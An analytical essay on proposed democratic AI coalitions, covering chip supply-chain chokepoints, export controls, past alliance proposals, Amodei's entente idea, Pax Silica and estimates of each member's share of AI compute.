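# Democratic Alliances and Coalition Strategies for AI

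## What AI alliances are for and who has proposed them

An AI coalition is a group of states that coordinate their policy on artificial intelligence, or on what goes into making it, whether or not a treaty binds them. Since 2019, think tanks, governments and, more recently, the head of a leading AI company have proposed many such groups. Most were to consist of democracies, and most were proposed with China in mind. Few were formed as proposed. The proposals start from the same two facts. No country makes everything an advanced AI system needs, and at some steps, called chokepoints, so few suppliers can do the work that one of them could halt the rest of production.

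### From ore to AI model

The chain begins with minerals, where China is strongest. According to *Pax Silica*, an analysis of chip diplomacy by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, China mines 69 per cent of the world's rare earths and refines almost 90 per cent. Refining matters more than mining because ore mined elsewhere often still goes through Chinese plants. China also has a near-monopoly on dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets, and in 2023 it put export controls on gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use.

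The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print circuits on discs of silicon with patterned light. Japanese firms lead in ultra-pure materials and some other critical machinery. American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make much of the equipment that etches and coats the discs.

American companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD, dominate the design of AI chips. Their engineers depend on specialised software from a few suppliers, chiefly Synopsys in the United States and Siemens in Germany. Neither company owns a factory for advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips that supply data fast enough to keep an AI processor from idling. Micron, an American firm, is a smaller third supplier.

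The finished chips go into data centres, which take money, land and electricity more than rare skill. American companies own the largest fleets, but no state holds a chokepoint at this stage. Developers then use this computing power, or "compute", to train models. The most capable ones, known as frontier models, come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies can turn customers away, but they cannot stop Chinese developers who can get chips from training their own models, so most coalition planning has dealt with hardware.

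The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain at which one region controls over 65 per cent of the world market. But buyers can often replace a supplier with two-thirds of a market in a year or two, at some expense, whereas nobody can replace ASML's best machines that quickly.

### How export controls reach abroad

An export control is a rule that bans the sale of listed goods, software, technology or services to foreign buyers, or requires a licence for it. In the United States, the Commerce Department keeps the list for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. A company that wants to ship a listed item to a restricted country or customer must apply for a licence, and the department can refuse.

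US export controls would do little about chips if they stopped at the American border, since a processor can go from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese buyer without entering the US. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad when they come directly from certain American technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule can reach practically every advanced chip. It covers only specified technologies and only sales to the destinations or buyers it names, so the Elcano Royal Institute is too broad in describing it as catching goods made with even a minimal amount of US technology. Even so, Washington can use the rule to regulate a Korean or Taiwanese company without the consent of that company's government, and this power affects every negotiation about joint controls.

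Those negotiations involve two generations of lithography machines, deep ultraviolet (DUV) and extreme ultraviolet (EUV). The most advanced DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer lines in a single exposure. A factory that has only DUV machines can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times with shifted patterns, but the extra steps raise costs and spoil more chips. EUV is therefore necessary for making the most advanced chips at scale. Only ASML sells EUV machines, so the Dutch government can block their sale by itself. Nikon of Japan competes with ASML in advanced DUV machines, so banning their sale requires both the Dutch and Japanese governments.

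### Four aims, four memberships

The people who propose AI coalitions want different things from them, and often several at once.

One aim is to keep a lead over China. An alliance with this aim needs every state that controls a chokepoint in the supply chain, whatever its politics, because a single supplier outside the agreement can undo it. Members need a common list of what to withhold, matching licensing decisions, and some way to punish cheating. They can try to deny China advanced chips altogether, or they can sell it the previous generation and use the revenue to stay ahead. In December 2025 the US decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, which the Elcano Royal Institute interprets as the second policy. Allies who have given up sales to deny China chips may well ask which policy the coalition is following.

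Another aim is to withstand coercion, such as a sudden stop in Chinese shipments of gallium. That requires mines, refineries and lenders outside the coercing state's reach. Members agree to finance new plants, hold shared reserves and insure one another's supply. An autocracy with ore or capital is a useful member. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has sovereign wealth funds and belongs to Pax Silica, the non-binding supply-chain initiative that the United States launched in December 2025.

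Members may also want to avoid depending on another power, possibly the United States. The Elcano Royal Institute distinguishes "allies", which form part of the American-led chip system, from "clients", which can buy from it on Washington's terms and would have lower priority in a crisis. A middle power, meaning a state with real economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China across AI as a whole, would want guaranteed access, a vote, and computing facilities that it can run without permission. All of these limit the freedom of the strongest member, which a policy of denial needs most.

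Finally, states may combine to manage AI's dangers, such as attacks on computer networks, engineered diseases, and systems that escape their operators' control. This requires the participation of the states where developers build the most capable models, which sooner or later include China. The useful rules are common tests and prompt reporting of accidents. A coalition formed to stay ahead of China excludes the country whose conduct its members most want to influence, and it leads officials on both sides to withhold information that safety work requires.

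*Agile Alliances*, a February 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives evidence that these differences are practical. It set out ten initiatives for the United States and named six "optimal partners" for each. No country is on all ten lists. Britain is on every list except the one for exploiting hardware chokepoints, which consists of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands. Taiwan and Israel are on no other list. Japan is the only one of those six countries that CSET also picked for making military AI systems interoperable, that is, able to exchange data and work together. The other partners for that initiative are Canada, Australia, Britain, Germany and Italy.

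Soon after the US election of November 2020, Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, argued in *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?* that members should build the group around intelligence, security and common export controls if its purpose is geopolitical, and around diplomacy if its purpose is to advance democratic norms. He doubted that one group could do both well, given how little time and money policymakers have for either. His argument does not rule out a broad coalition, but anyone who proposes one needs to show which aim gives way when two of them conflict.

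### The proposals of 2019 to 2021

*Agile Alliances*, a CSET report, recommended that the United States defend against what it called digital authoritarianism, pool resources with like-minded countries, and project influence through safe and reliable AI. Instead of creating a new body, Washington would use whichever of NATO, the European Union, the G7 and the OECD suited each task. The report assumed goodwill toward the United States, which had some support at the time. In CSET's survey of officials from more than a dozen allies and partners, 80 per cent said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. Governments took up the report's recommendation on chokepoints, and the United States later aligned some of its controls on chipmaking tools with the Netherlands and Japan.

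Others wanted an organisation. Former American officials suggested a "Tech 10" in 2019. In May 2020 the British government began to propose a "Democracy 10" or D10, made up of the G7 countries plus Australia, India and South Korea, chiefly to find alternatives to the 5G network equipment of the Chinese firm Huawei. Britain invited those three countries and South Africa as guests to the G7 summit it hosted in June 2021, but its D10 plan went no further. The Atlantic Council's *From the G7 to a D10* (2021) recommended a formal D10 with the European Union in place of India. India, South Africa and Brazil might join later if doubts about their like-mindedness could be overcome.

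The most detailed design was *Common Code* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that worked with partners in Germany and Japan. It named eleven core members: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United States and, as a non-voting member, the European Union. The group would operate without a treaty and decide by consensus. Leaders and ministers would meet once a year and senior officials every quarter. Its first tasks would include creating a jointly funded consortium to build chip factories, at $10 billion to $20 billion each, and setting common export controls on chipmaking tools sold to China.

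Requiring consensus reassures small members and does no harm when a group is drafting norms on surveillance technology. But the rule is poorly suited to export controls, because it would have let any of ten governments veto measures that reduced its own companies' sales.

In the same month, Jared Cohen, then at Google's parent company, and Richard Fontaine, who heads CNAS, proposed the T-12, an informal forum of "techno-democracies" modeled on the G7. CNAS's *Unite technodemocracies* (2021) lists the proposed founding members as the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Finland, Sweden, Australia, Canada, South Korea, Israel, India and Japan. The list leaves out the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Taiwan, where TSMC is based. These omissions hardly matter for agreeing on rules about facial recognition, but they do matter for controlling chips.

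At the launch of the CNAS report, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, said she would build a coalition around a democratic model for governing technology, whereas CNAS had grouped countries by technical capacity. She also warned that "peeling off" individual EU states could weaken the Union (CNAS, *Transcript from Common Code*, 2020). Feldstein added that the member states have handed most powers over digital policy to the EU, so a club that included only two or three of them would lack the people who make the decisions.

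Neither the CNAS alliance nor the T-12 was formed. A year after proposing the T-12, Cohen and Fontaine wrote that the techno-democracies still had no forum for coordination. Governments instead spread the agenda over smaller working groups. Goodman and Roberts (2021), in *Toward a T12*, listed those set up in the Biden administration's first months: one on critical and emerging technology within the Quad (the United States, Japan, Australia and India), another under a US–Japan partnership, and the EU–US Trade and Technology Council. They expected trouble with all of them because allied firms competed for the same customers, governments favoured their own companies, and Europeans treated data privacy as a fundamental right while Americans were still arguing about it.

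The US National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made the official American case for AI alliances. *The transatlantic alliance needs to work together to gain technological edge* (Golden, 2020) reports that the commission's speakers were already pressing for joint AI research at a transatlantic event in October 2020. The commission's final report, in March 2021, recommended an "Emerging Technology Coalition" of allies, a multilateral AI research institute, and joint controls with the Netherlands and Japan on EUV and advanced DUV lithography machines. The commission closed that October, and of its three proposals, only the lithography controls became policy on anything like the scale it had in mind.

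Ministers led the Trade and Technology Council, which had working groups on standards, supply chains, export controls and investment screening. They met six times between September 2021 and April 2024. The meetings produced a joint roadmap on AI risk and a useful channel for coordinating sanctions on Russia, but no common policy on chips for China, and they ended when the Biden administration left office. The council depended on executive commitments, which a new president could decline to act on.

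The Global Partnership on AI lasted longest of the bodies from that period and required the least of its members. Fifteen founders, including India and Mexico, launched it in 2020 to collaborate on shared principles, and it withholds nothing from anyone. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, it merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024 and is open to new countries if the existing members agree.

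### Amodei's entente

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, revived the idea in *Machines of Loving Grace* and made a much larger claim for it. He proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share in AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy (the "carrot"). Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the bargain than continuing to compete. The optimistic result would be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

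The 2024 version took up a few paragraphs. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, gave the coalition an agenda. He thanked Fontaine and Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, among others, for comments on the draft, which shows how directly the ideas of 2020 had reached him.

Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. Amodei says existing US controls have played a major part in the American lead, and he wants allies to adopt similar ones. He calls two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. He does not say who would decide when two members want the same scarce chips, which belong to private companies.

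Members would also coordinate their rules on AI's risks. At home, Amodei wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models and governments to have the power to block any that fail. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Compatible standards abroad would spare companies duplicate compliance work and let regulators learn from one another. Members' police and intelligence services would also cooperate, for instance against terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI.

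For mutual defence, the coalition would make sure it produced enough AI-led cyberdefences, drones and classified computing power, and members would share intelligence. This is less than an alliance in the usual sense, because Amodei names no event that would oblige one member to aid another, as an armed attack does in NATO.

The most demanding condition is that members reject AI-powered repression. They would need safeguards like those he recommends for the United States: oversight of autonomous weapons by courts and legislatures, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, and an end to bulk government purchases of citizens' data for analysis. He writes that US law still allowed such purchases at the time, so the United States, the coalition's leading member, would have had to change its laws to qualify.

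Ideologically aligned democracies would start the coalition, and countries "less naturally aligned" could join once they met its standards, drawn by trade, faster approval of new medicines and help in containing job losses. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would join. The plan also includes pressure, since Amodei wants staying outside to become "less and less attractive". The larger change from 2024 is that a country must now restrain its own use of AI to join, whereas before it had to support the coalition's strategy. The governments that most need restraining therefore have the least reason to apply.

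Amodei has a commercial interest in the plan, which is a reason to check his argument but does not refute it. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* points out that Anthropic filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June 2026 and released a new model, Claude Fable 5, in the week the essay appeared. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the protection it seeks against "distillation", the training of one model on the outputs of another, would do the same. Anthropic's *Policy* page adds that the company has provided Claude to all three branches of the US government and has formal agreements with Britain and Australia, so the members of a coalition that buys AI for defence and public services would be customers for Anthropic. Critics whom The Decoder cited in January 2026 accused the company of stoking fear to limit competition.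 But the testing regime would also bind Anthropic, and Amodei had set out the core of the plan twenty months before the filing.

The argument rests on the claim that a lead in AI brings decisive power. Amodei expects AI to become something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two if present trends hold. He reasons that a government with 100 million such minds could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to weapons research, 10 million to making drones, and so on. A nation even three years behind might then face its rival as medieval swordsmen would face US Marines of the Second World War. A second claim is that AI could make repression easier. Authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers, who can refuse, and Anthropic's *2028*, a paper on US–Chinese competition, warns that powerful AI may remove that limit. If both claims hold, almost any cost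 to allied chip firms is justified.

Some parts of the premise are more secure than others. After the advances of 2026, it is hard to dispute that AI will matter greatly to armies and economies. It is less clear that a lead of the size a coalition can hold would be decisive. The Elcano Royal Institute puts the American lead over China in advanced chips at six to eighteen months, down from the four to five years that Washington aimed for in 2021, while Amodei's comparison assumes a three-year lead in AI. He could reply that AI now advances more in eighteen months than it used to in three years, and that tighter controls would widen the gap. History only partly supports him. His own comparison is to the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin during that period. The United States also failed to win the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan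 despite a great technical advantage.

Some critics reject the whole strategy. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, says it goes against America's own security interests, and Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, responds to the later essay. But a government can doubt that AI will decide wars and still want a coalition, because shared mineral reserves would protect factories and common tests for dangerous models would be useful either way. Strict denial is harder for such a government to justify, because allied firms lose their Chinese sales now in return for a lead whose value depends almost entirely on Amodei being right.

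## Counting what each member brings

A government choosing among these designs needs to know what the members would have between them, and whether that is more than China has. It also needs a rule for which country an asset belongs to, since neither owning a company's home country nor hosting its facilities gives a government control by itself. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and records separately the positions each country's companies hold and the positions its territory hosts. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four, including plants that assemble and test chips.

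The counting rule matters most for AI chips. Nvidia is based in the United States, but its processors are made in Taiwan, so a total that excludes the United States loses all of them if chips are counted by company headquarters and almost none if they are counted by place of manufacture.

### Compute with and without the United States

The most quoted estimate in early 2026 gave the United States about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 15 per cent. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, printed it with less than 5 per cent for the European Union and 5 per cent for everyone else. The US and Chinese figures match a dataset of large chip clusters that Epoch AI, a research group, had compiled up to May 2025. On these numbers, a coalition that includes the United States has up to 85 per cent. Without the United States, it has at most 10 per cent, which is less than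 China's share, and it has even less if the Gulf states stay out.

Newer data reverse the second result. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves 18 per cent elsewhere, so a coalition could have up to 90 per cent with the United States and up to 18 per cent without it, still well above China's share. But the 18 per cent includes compute in the Gulf states, Malaysia and other countries that a club of democracies might leave out. To match China without the United States, members would need to host at least 10 of those 18 percentage points.

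The two estimates count different things, so the reversal does not prove that America's allies overtook China in a year and a half. The older one added up clusters that researchers could find, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warned that its Chinese figures were lower bounds. The newer one tracks chips through customs records, which works because almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The same report puts China's share at 18 per cent when measured by number of chips instead of computing power, since China relies more on weaker chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data but measures in gigawatts, and gets about 11 per cent.

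Smuggling could reverse the result again. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a 2022 Nvidia processor that analysts use as a unit) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or 12 per cent of the 17.1 million worldwide in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which is close to the customs figure. But Epoch's range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, China would have about 17 per cent of the world total, and if the US share stayed at 72 per cent, everyone else would have 11 per cent.

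The true figure may be in the upper half of that range. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. An H100 with its cooling and networking uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so that is roughly a million H100s, though some may have arrived in 2026. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the customs method would count toward the host country's total.

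Ownership weakens the allies' position further. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of their data centres are in allied countries. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) found that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appeared to have less computing power than one cluster in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. They found no major site in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

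The democracies other than the United States probably have about as much compute as China, within a few percentage points, and American companies probably own much of it. *Compute Forecast* projects a similar balance in 2031, with 15 per cent for China, 5 per cent for Europe and 11 per cent for the rest of the world outside the United States.

### The other layers

David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. The forecast for Huawei is 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1 to 2 per cent as many. The US figure must count chips that American companies design, since Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of them.

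The gap in private investment is almost as wide. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites Stanford figures for 2025 of nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, puts the world total at $344.7 billion, which leaves about $46 billion for all other countries. That is nearly four times the Chinese figure, but the Chinese figure excludes most state money.

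Without the United States, the allies are far behind China in notable models, meaning those that Epoch AI lists as historically important or widely used. The Next Web (2026) reports the Stanford count for 2025 as 50 American models and 30 Chinese. Data Party THU, in *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, adds five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France and Britain, for a total of eight. South Korea's science ministry, which Brookings cites, counts 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight Korean models for the same year. Its figures are higher probably because Epoch keeps adding to its list.

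A broader count reverses this result. In MUFG's cumulative total of AI models for 2018 to 2025, China has 849, while Europe and Central Asia (666) and the rest of East Asia and the Pacific (330) together have 996. Those regions include Russia, however. The total also counts small specialised models the same as frontier ones, so the shorter list is the better guide to who can build leading systems.

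Electricity is China's strongest layer after minerals. Adamson, Khan and colleagues wrote in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (October 2025) that China has multiple times the generating capacity of the United States. But national capacity is a poor measure of what a member can offer, because a data centre needs a connection soon. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt American site and found that a year's delay would cost it more than $500 million over its life, which is more than doubling its electricity price would cost. They ranked the United States and the United Arab Emirates highest among countries and Germany last. If American projects took one year longer, the United States would drop to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

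Talent is the hardest layer to count. The United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Adamson and colleagues note that China produces more PhD graduates in science and engineering than the United States. Many Chinese graduates then work in American laboratories, so counts by nationality and by workplace differ.

In the table, the column without the United States often covers every other country except China, so it is an upper limit for any real coalition.

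| Layer | With the US | Without the US | China | Date | Method and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | Up to 90% | Up to 18% | About 10% | 2022 to October 2026 | Customs records and Chinese output; Epoch AI |
| AI chip output (B300 equivalents) | 6.89 million | Almost none by designer, almost all by factory | 62,000–160,000 | 2026 | Production forecast; Feith |
| EUV machines | All | All | None on sale | 2026 | Count of suppliers; Elcano Royal Institute |
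| HBM | Three main makers | Two of the three | Huawei short of supply | 2026 | Count of suppliers; Epoch AI on Huawei |
| Generating capacity | No joint count | No joint count | Multiple times the US total | October 2025 | Comparison of two countries; Adamson and colleagues |
| Private AI investment | Up to $332 billion | Up to $46 billion | $12.4 billion | 2025 | Reported private investment, most state funds excluded; Brookings, Machine Herald |
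| Talent | Most AI researchers (US) | No joint count | More science and engineering PhDs than the US | 2025–26 | Two unlike measures; Stanford HAI, Adamson and colleagues |
| Notable models | 58 | 8 | 30 | 2025 | Expert selection; The Next Web, Data Party THU |
| Refined rare earths | Little over 10% | Little over 10% at most | Almost 90% | 2025 | Share of world refining; Elcano Royal Institute |

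### Why adding shares misleads

Governments do not own most of what the table credits to them. According to Stanford HAI, the US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, which is about 7 per cent of what private investors spent in 2025 alone. Washington might commandeer data centres in a war, but normally it is one customer among many, and the owners use the chips for whatever is profitable.

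American compute is also divided among private companies. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because researchers cannot do all their work in parallel, Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed. If China pooled its compute in one national project while American companies kept competing, the gap between the leading projects would shrink further.

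Money is easier to move between uses than chips, but the Chinese total is unreliable. Machine Herald cites a Stanford figure of $912 billion that passed through Chinese government guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds, between 2000 and 2023. That figure covers many industries over 24 years, so it isn't comparable to one year of American AI investment. Even so, if a small part of it went to AI, the true ratio of American to Chinese investment is well below the 23 to one that private figures give. Corporate budgets offer a check. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 with Alibaba's plan to spend $53 billion over three years. Alibaba is only one company, but the American lead in spending is clearly real.

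Adding also treats inputs as interchangeable. An AI chip needs a logic wafer, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies as the three main bottlenecks in production. If members can make enough wafers for 10 million chips, packaging for eight million and memory for six million, they can finish only six million chips. A new member with a wafer factory would raise the coalition's share of world wafer capacity but not its chip output, whereas a new memory plant would raise output at once.

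Trade figures are just as poor a guide to bargaining power. The Asset's *AI rewires trade* puts Malaysia's share of world trade in AI-related goods at 4 per cent and Japan's at 3 per cent, yet chipmakers could replace Malaysian assembly plants far more easily than Japanese materials. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China supplies only a little over 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy. China's hold on rare earths gives it far more leverage than that share suggests.

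### What stops if one member leaves

A member's leverage shows when one supposes that it withdraws, and then asks what stops, how soon, and who could take over the work.

If Taiwan withdrew, the supply of new AI chips would nearly stop within months, because no other company could take over TSMC's orders. Existing data centres would keep running. China would suffer as well. Epoch AI used input-output tables, which trace what each industry buys from the others, to estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States.

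A Dutch withdrawal would take longer to hurt. Chipmakers could keep using the EUV machines they have while spare parts lasted, but nobody could equip a new factory for the most advanced chips. Germany has some of the same power, because ASML, which makes the machines, depends on the German company Zeiss for their mirrors. A ranking based only on data centres would miss this and put Germany near the bottom.

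South Korea's exit would remove two of the three main HBM makers, and Micron could not fill the gap quickly. Newer chips also use more HBM. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* finds that HBM rose from about half of component costs at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. According to the unsigned *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, Japan has 55 per cent of the wafer market and 70 per cent of the market for photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography requires. If Japan left, factories could run on their stocks for a while but would then have to slow down.

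If Britain, Canada or France left, the coalition would lose researchers, capital, some promising sites for data centres and a few good models. It could partly replace all of these, and no production line would stop. Nearly every list of proposed members includes these countries, so the case for including them rests on other contributions, such as intelligence, diplomacy or testing.

If the United States left, the coalition would lose the leading chip designs, much of the design software, essential factory tools and most of its compute. The remaining members would still have the factories and the lithography machines, but few competitive AI chips to make. The United States would also be in trouble, since it cannot replace Dutch machines, Korean memory or Taiwanese factories for years. This mutual dependence gives allies more bargaining power than their 18 per cent share of compute alone would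 give them, if they use it together.

For a coalition that wants to deny technology to China, whether a member sells to China matters more than whether it stays in the coalition. If the Dutch government left but kept its export ban, it would do little harm to the policy. Letting ASML sell EUV machines to China would ruin the policy, even if the Netherlands remained a member.

### Which leads are likely to last

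China's AI models are already close to America's. Stanford's comparison had the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, and in November Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the lead at six to nine months. Model-building methods spread quickly through publications, open releases and people changing jobs, so a coalition should not count on a lead in models. The American advantage in talent is also shrinking. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. China is ahead in electricity and refined minerals, and the Elcano Royal Institute expects some dependence on Chinese refining to last at least a decade even if others build new plants.

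The coalition's lead is strongest in the machines, memory and factories behind advanced chips, and it is growing there. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei and finds that the best American chips, now about five times as powerful as Huawei's, would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The Elcano Royal Institute disagrees and predicts that China will dominate key parts of the chip supply chain within a few years. That may prove right for older chips, but the production estimates don't support it for AI processors.

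A lead in chip production matters more than a lead in chips already installed. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the latest year's chips make up about 60 per cent of all the compute ever sold, and a country that bought none for a year would see its share fall by more than half. If China had 10 per cent of the world's compute and Washington let it buy a quarter of the next year's output, its share would almost double to 19 per cent. Its old chips would make up 4 per cent of the new total and its purchases 15 per cent. The coalition's strongest lead therefore depends on licensing decisions that its members make every year.

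## Choosing the members: democracies only or a wider group

Some of the countries with assets that an AI coalition needs are not democracies, and many democracies have little that the other members need. A coalition's founders can choose members by political system and accept gaps in the supply chain, or choose them by assets and accept governments that jail their critics. The proposals of 2019 to 2021 mostly used political systems as the criterion, while Pax Silica, the largest AI coalition the United States has formed, uses assets.

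### The case for a democratic club

Shared values matter most when members want to write rules about how governments use AI. A government that faces courts, elections and a critical press has reasons at home to keep a promise not to track its opponents with AI. An autocrat can sign the same promise and break it, and nobody in the country can safely complain. If autocratic governments help write the rules, the rules will probably be weak on surveillance.

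Democracies also disagree with each other about AI, sometimes more than they disagree with autocracies. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, spoke in January 2026 of "real material policy and philosophical differences" between the United States and the European Union, according to Science|Business, a news service on research policy. The EU had passed its AI Act, a broad law on risky uses of AI, while the US government opposed almost any restriction. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which have no comparable law, joined Pax Silica that month.

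Elected governments can claim to act for their citizens, which makes it easier for outsiders to accept the rules they agree on. But even in a democracy, a government's signature does not prove public consent. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports mass protests in the Philippines against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

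The most practical argument for admitting only democracies is that they may be better at protecting shared secrets. Governments that police exports together have to tell one another which companies they suspect and how they found out. Independent courts and journalists make it harder for officials to sell such information undetected. But spies can operate in democracies too, and sharing information with more members raises the risk of a leak whatever their politics. Suppose that each member has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a shared file in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one leak is then 18 per cent with ten members and 40 per cent with 25. The 2 per cent is invented, but the risk would also rise with membership at any other small figure.

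In Fortune's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica AI* (2025), Durante, of the National University of Singapore, argues that a small founding group can coordinate early on sensitive issues, while an "outer ring" of other countries contributes without signing. This supports keeping the group small more than it supports limiting it to democracies.

### The case for whoever holds an input

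A club of democracies only could include nearly all of the advanced chip industry, but it would be short of minerals and would give up some of the easiest sources of energy and capital. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* argues that Australia and India cannot meet the coalition's mineral needs by themselves, and that rivals will fill the gap if mineral producers stay outside. It says the UAE and Qatar have energy and abundant state capital. By the time it was published, at least three Pax Silica members had promised money from their sovereign wealth funds.

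A coalition's share of chipmaking capacity is easy to overstate. Helberg told the Hudson Institute in January 2026 that the Pax Silica countries had roughly 76 per cent of the world's capacity, but he must have been counting Taiwan, which had not signed. Taiwan and China each have about a fifth of the world's capacity, so the nine countries that had signed by then could have had at most about 60 per cent.

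A coalition can also buy from a country without admitting it. Kazakhstan supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors in 2025, the year before it joined Pax Silica, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Membership is worthwhile only if it changes what a supplier does in a crisis or stops it from handing a mine or a port to a rival. Helberg gave the example of waking up to a headline that a partner's biggest port now belonged to a foreign military. Preventing that takes firm commitments, which are harder to get every member to accept in a wider group.

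Since the two cases mostly concern different tasks, it is tempting to let in many countries but give them different rights.

### Ranking allies: the AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. It was the clearest list the US government has published of which countries it trusted with compute, though it was not a coalition, since no other government signed it.

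The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. All are democracies, and buyers there could import chips almost freely. The bottom tier contained China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states under US arms embargoes, and the rule almost entirely barred sales to them.

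Every other country fell into the second tier. Each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips in total by the end of 2027, or 0.3 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and a government could double it by reaching a security agreement with Washington. Large cloud companies from top-tier countries could apply for approval to build beyond the caps, but they could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI compute in any one second-tier country.

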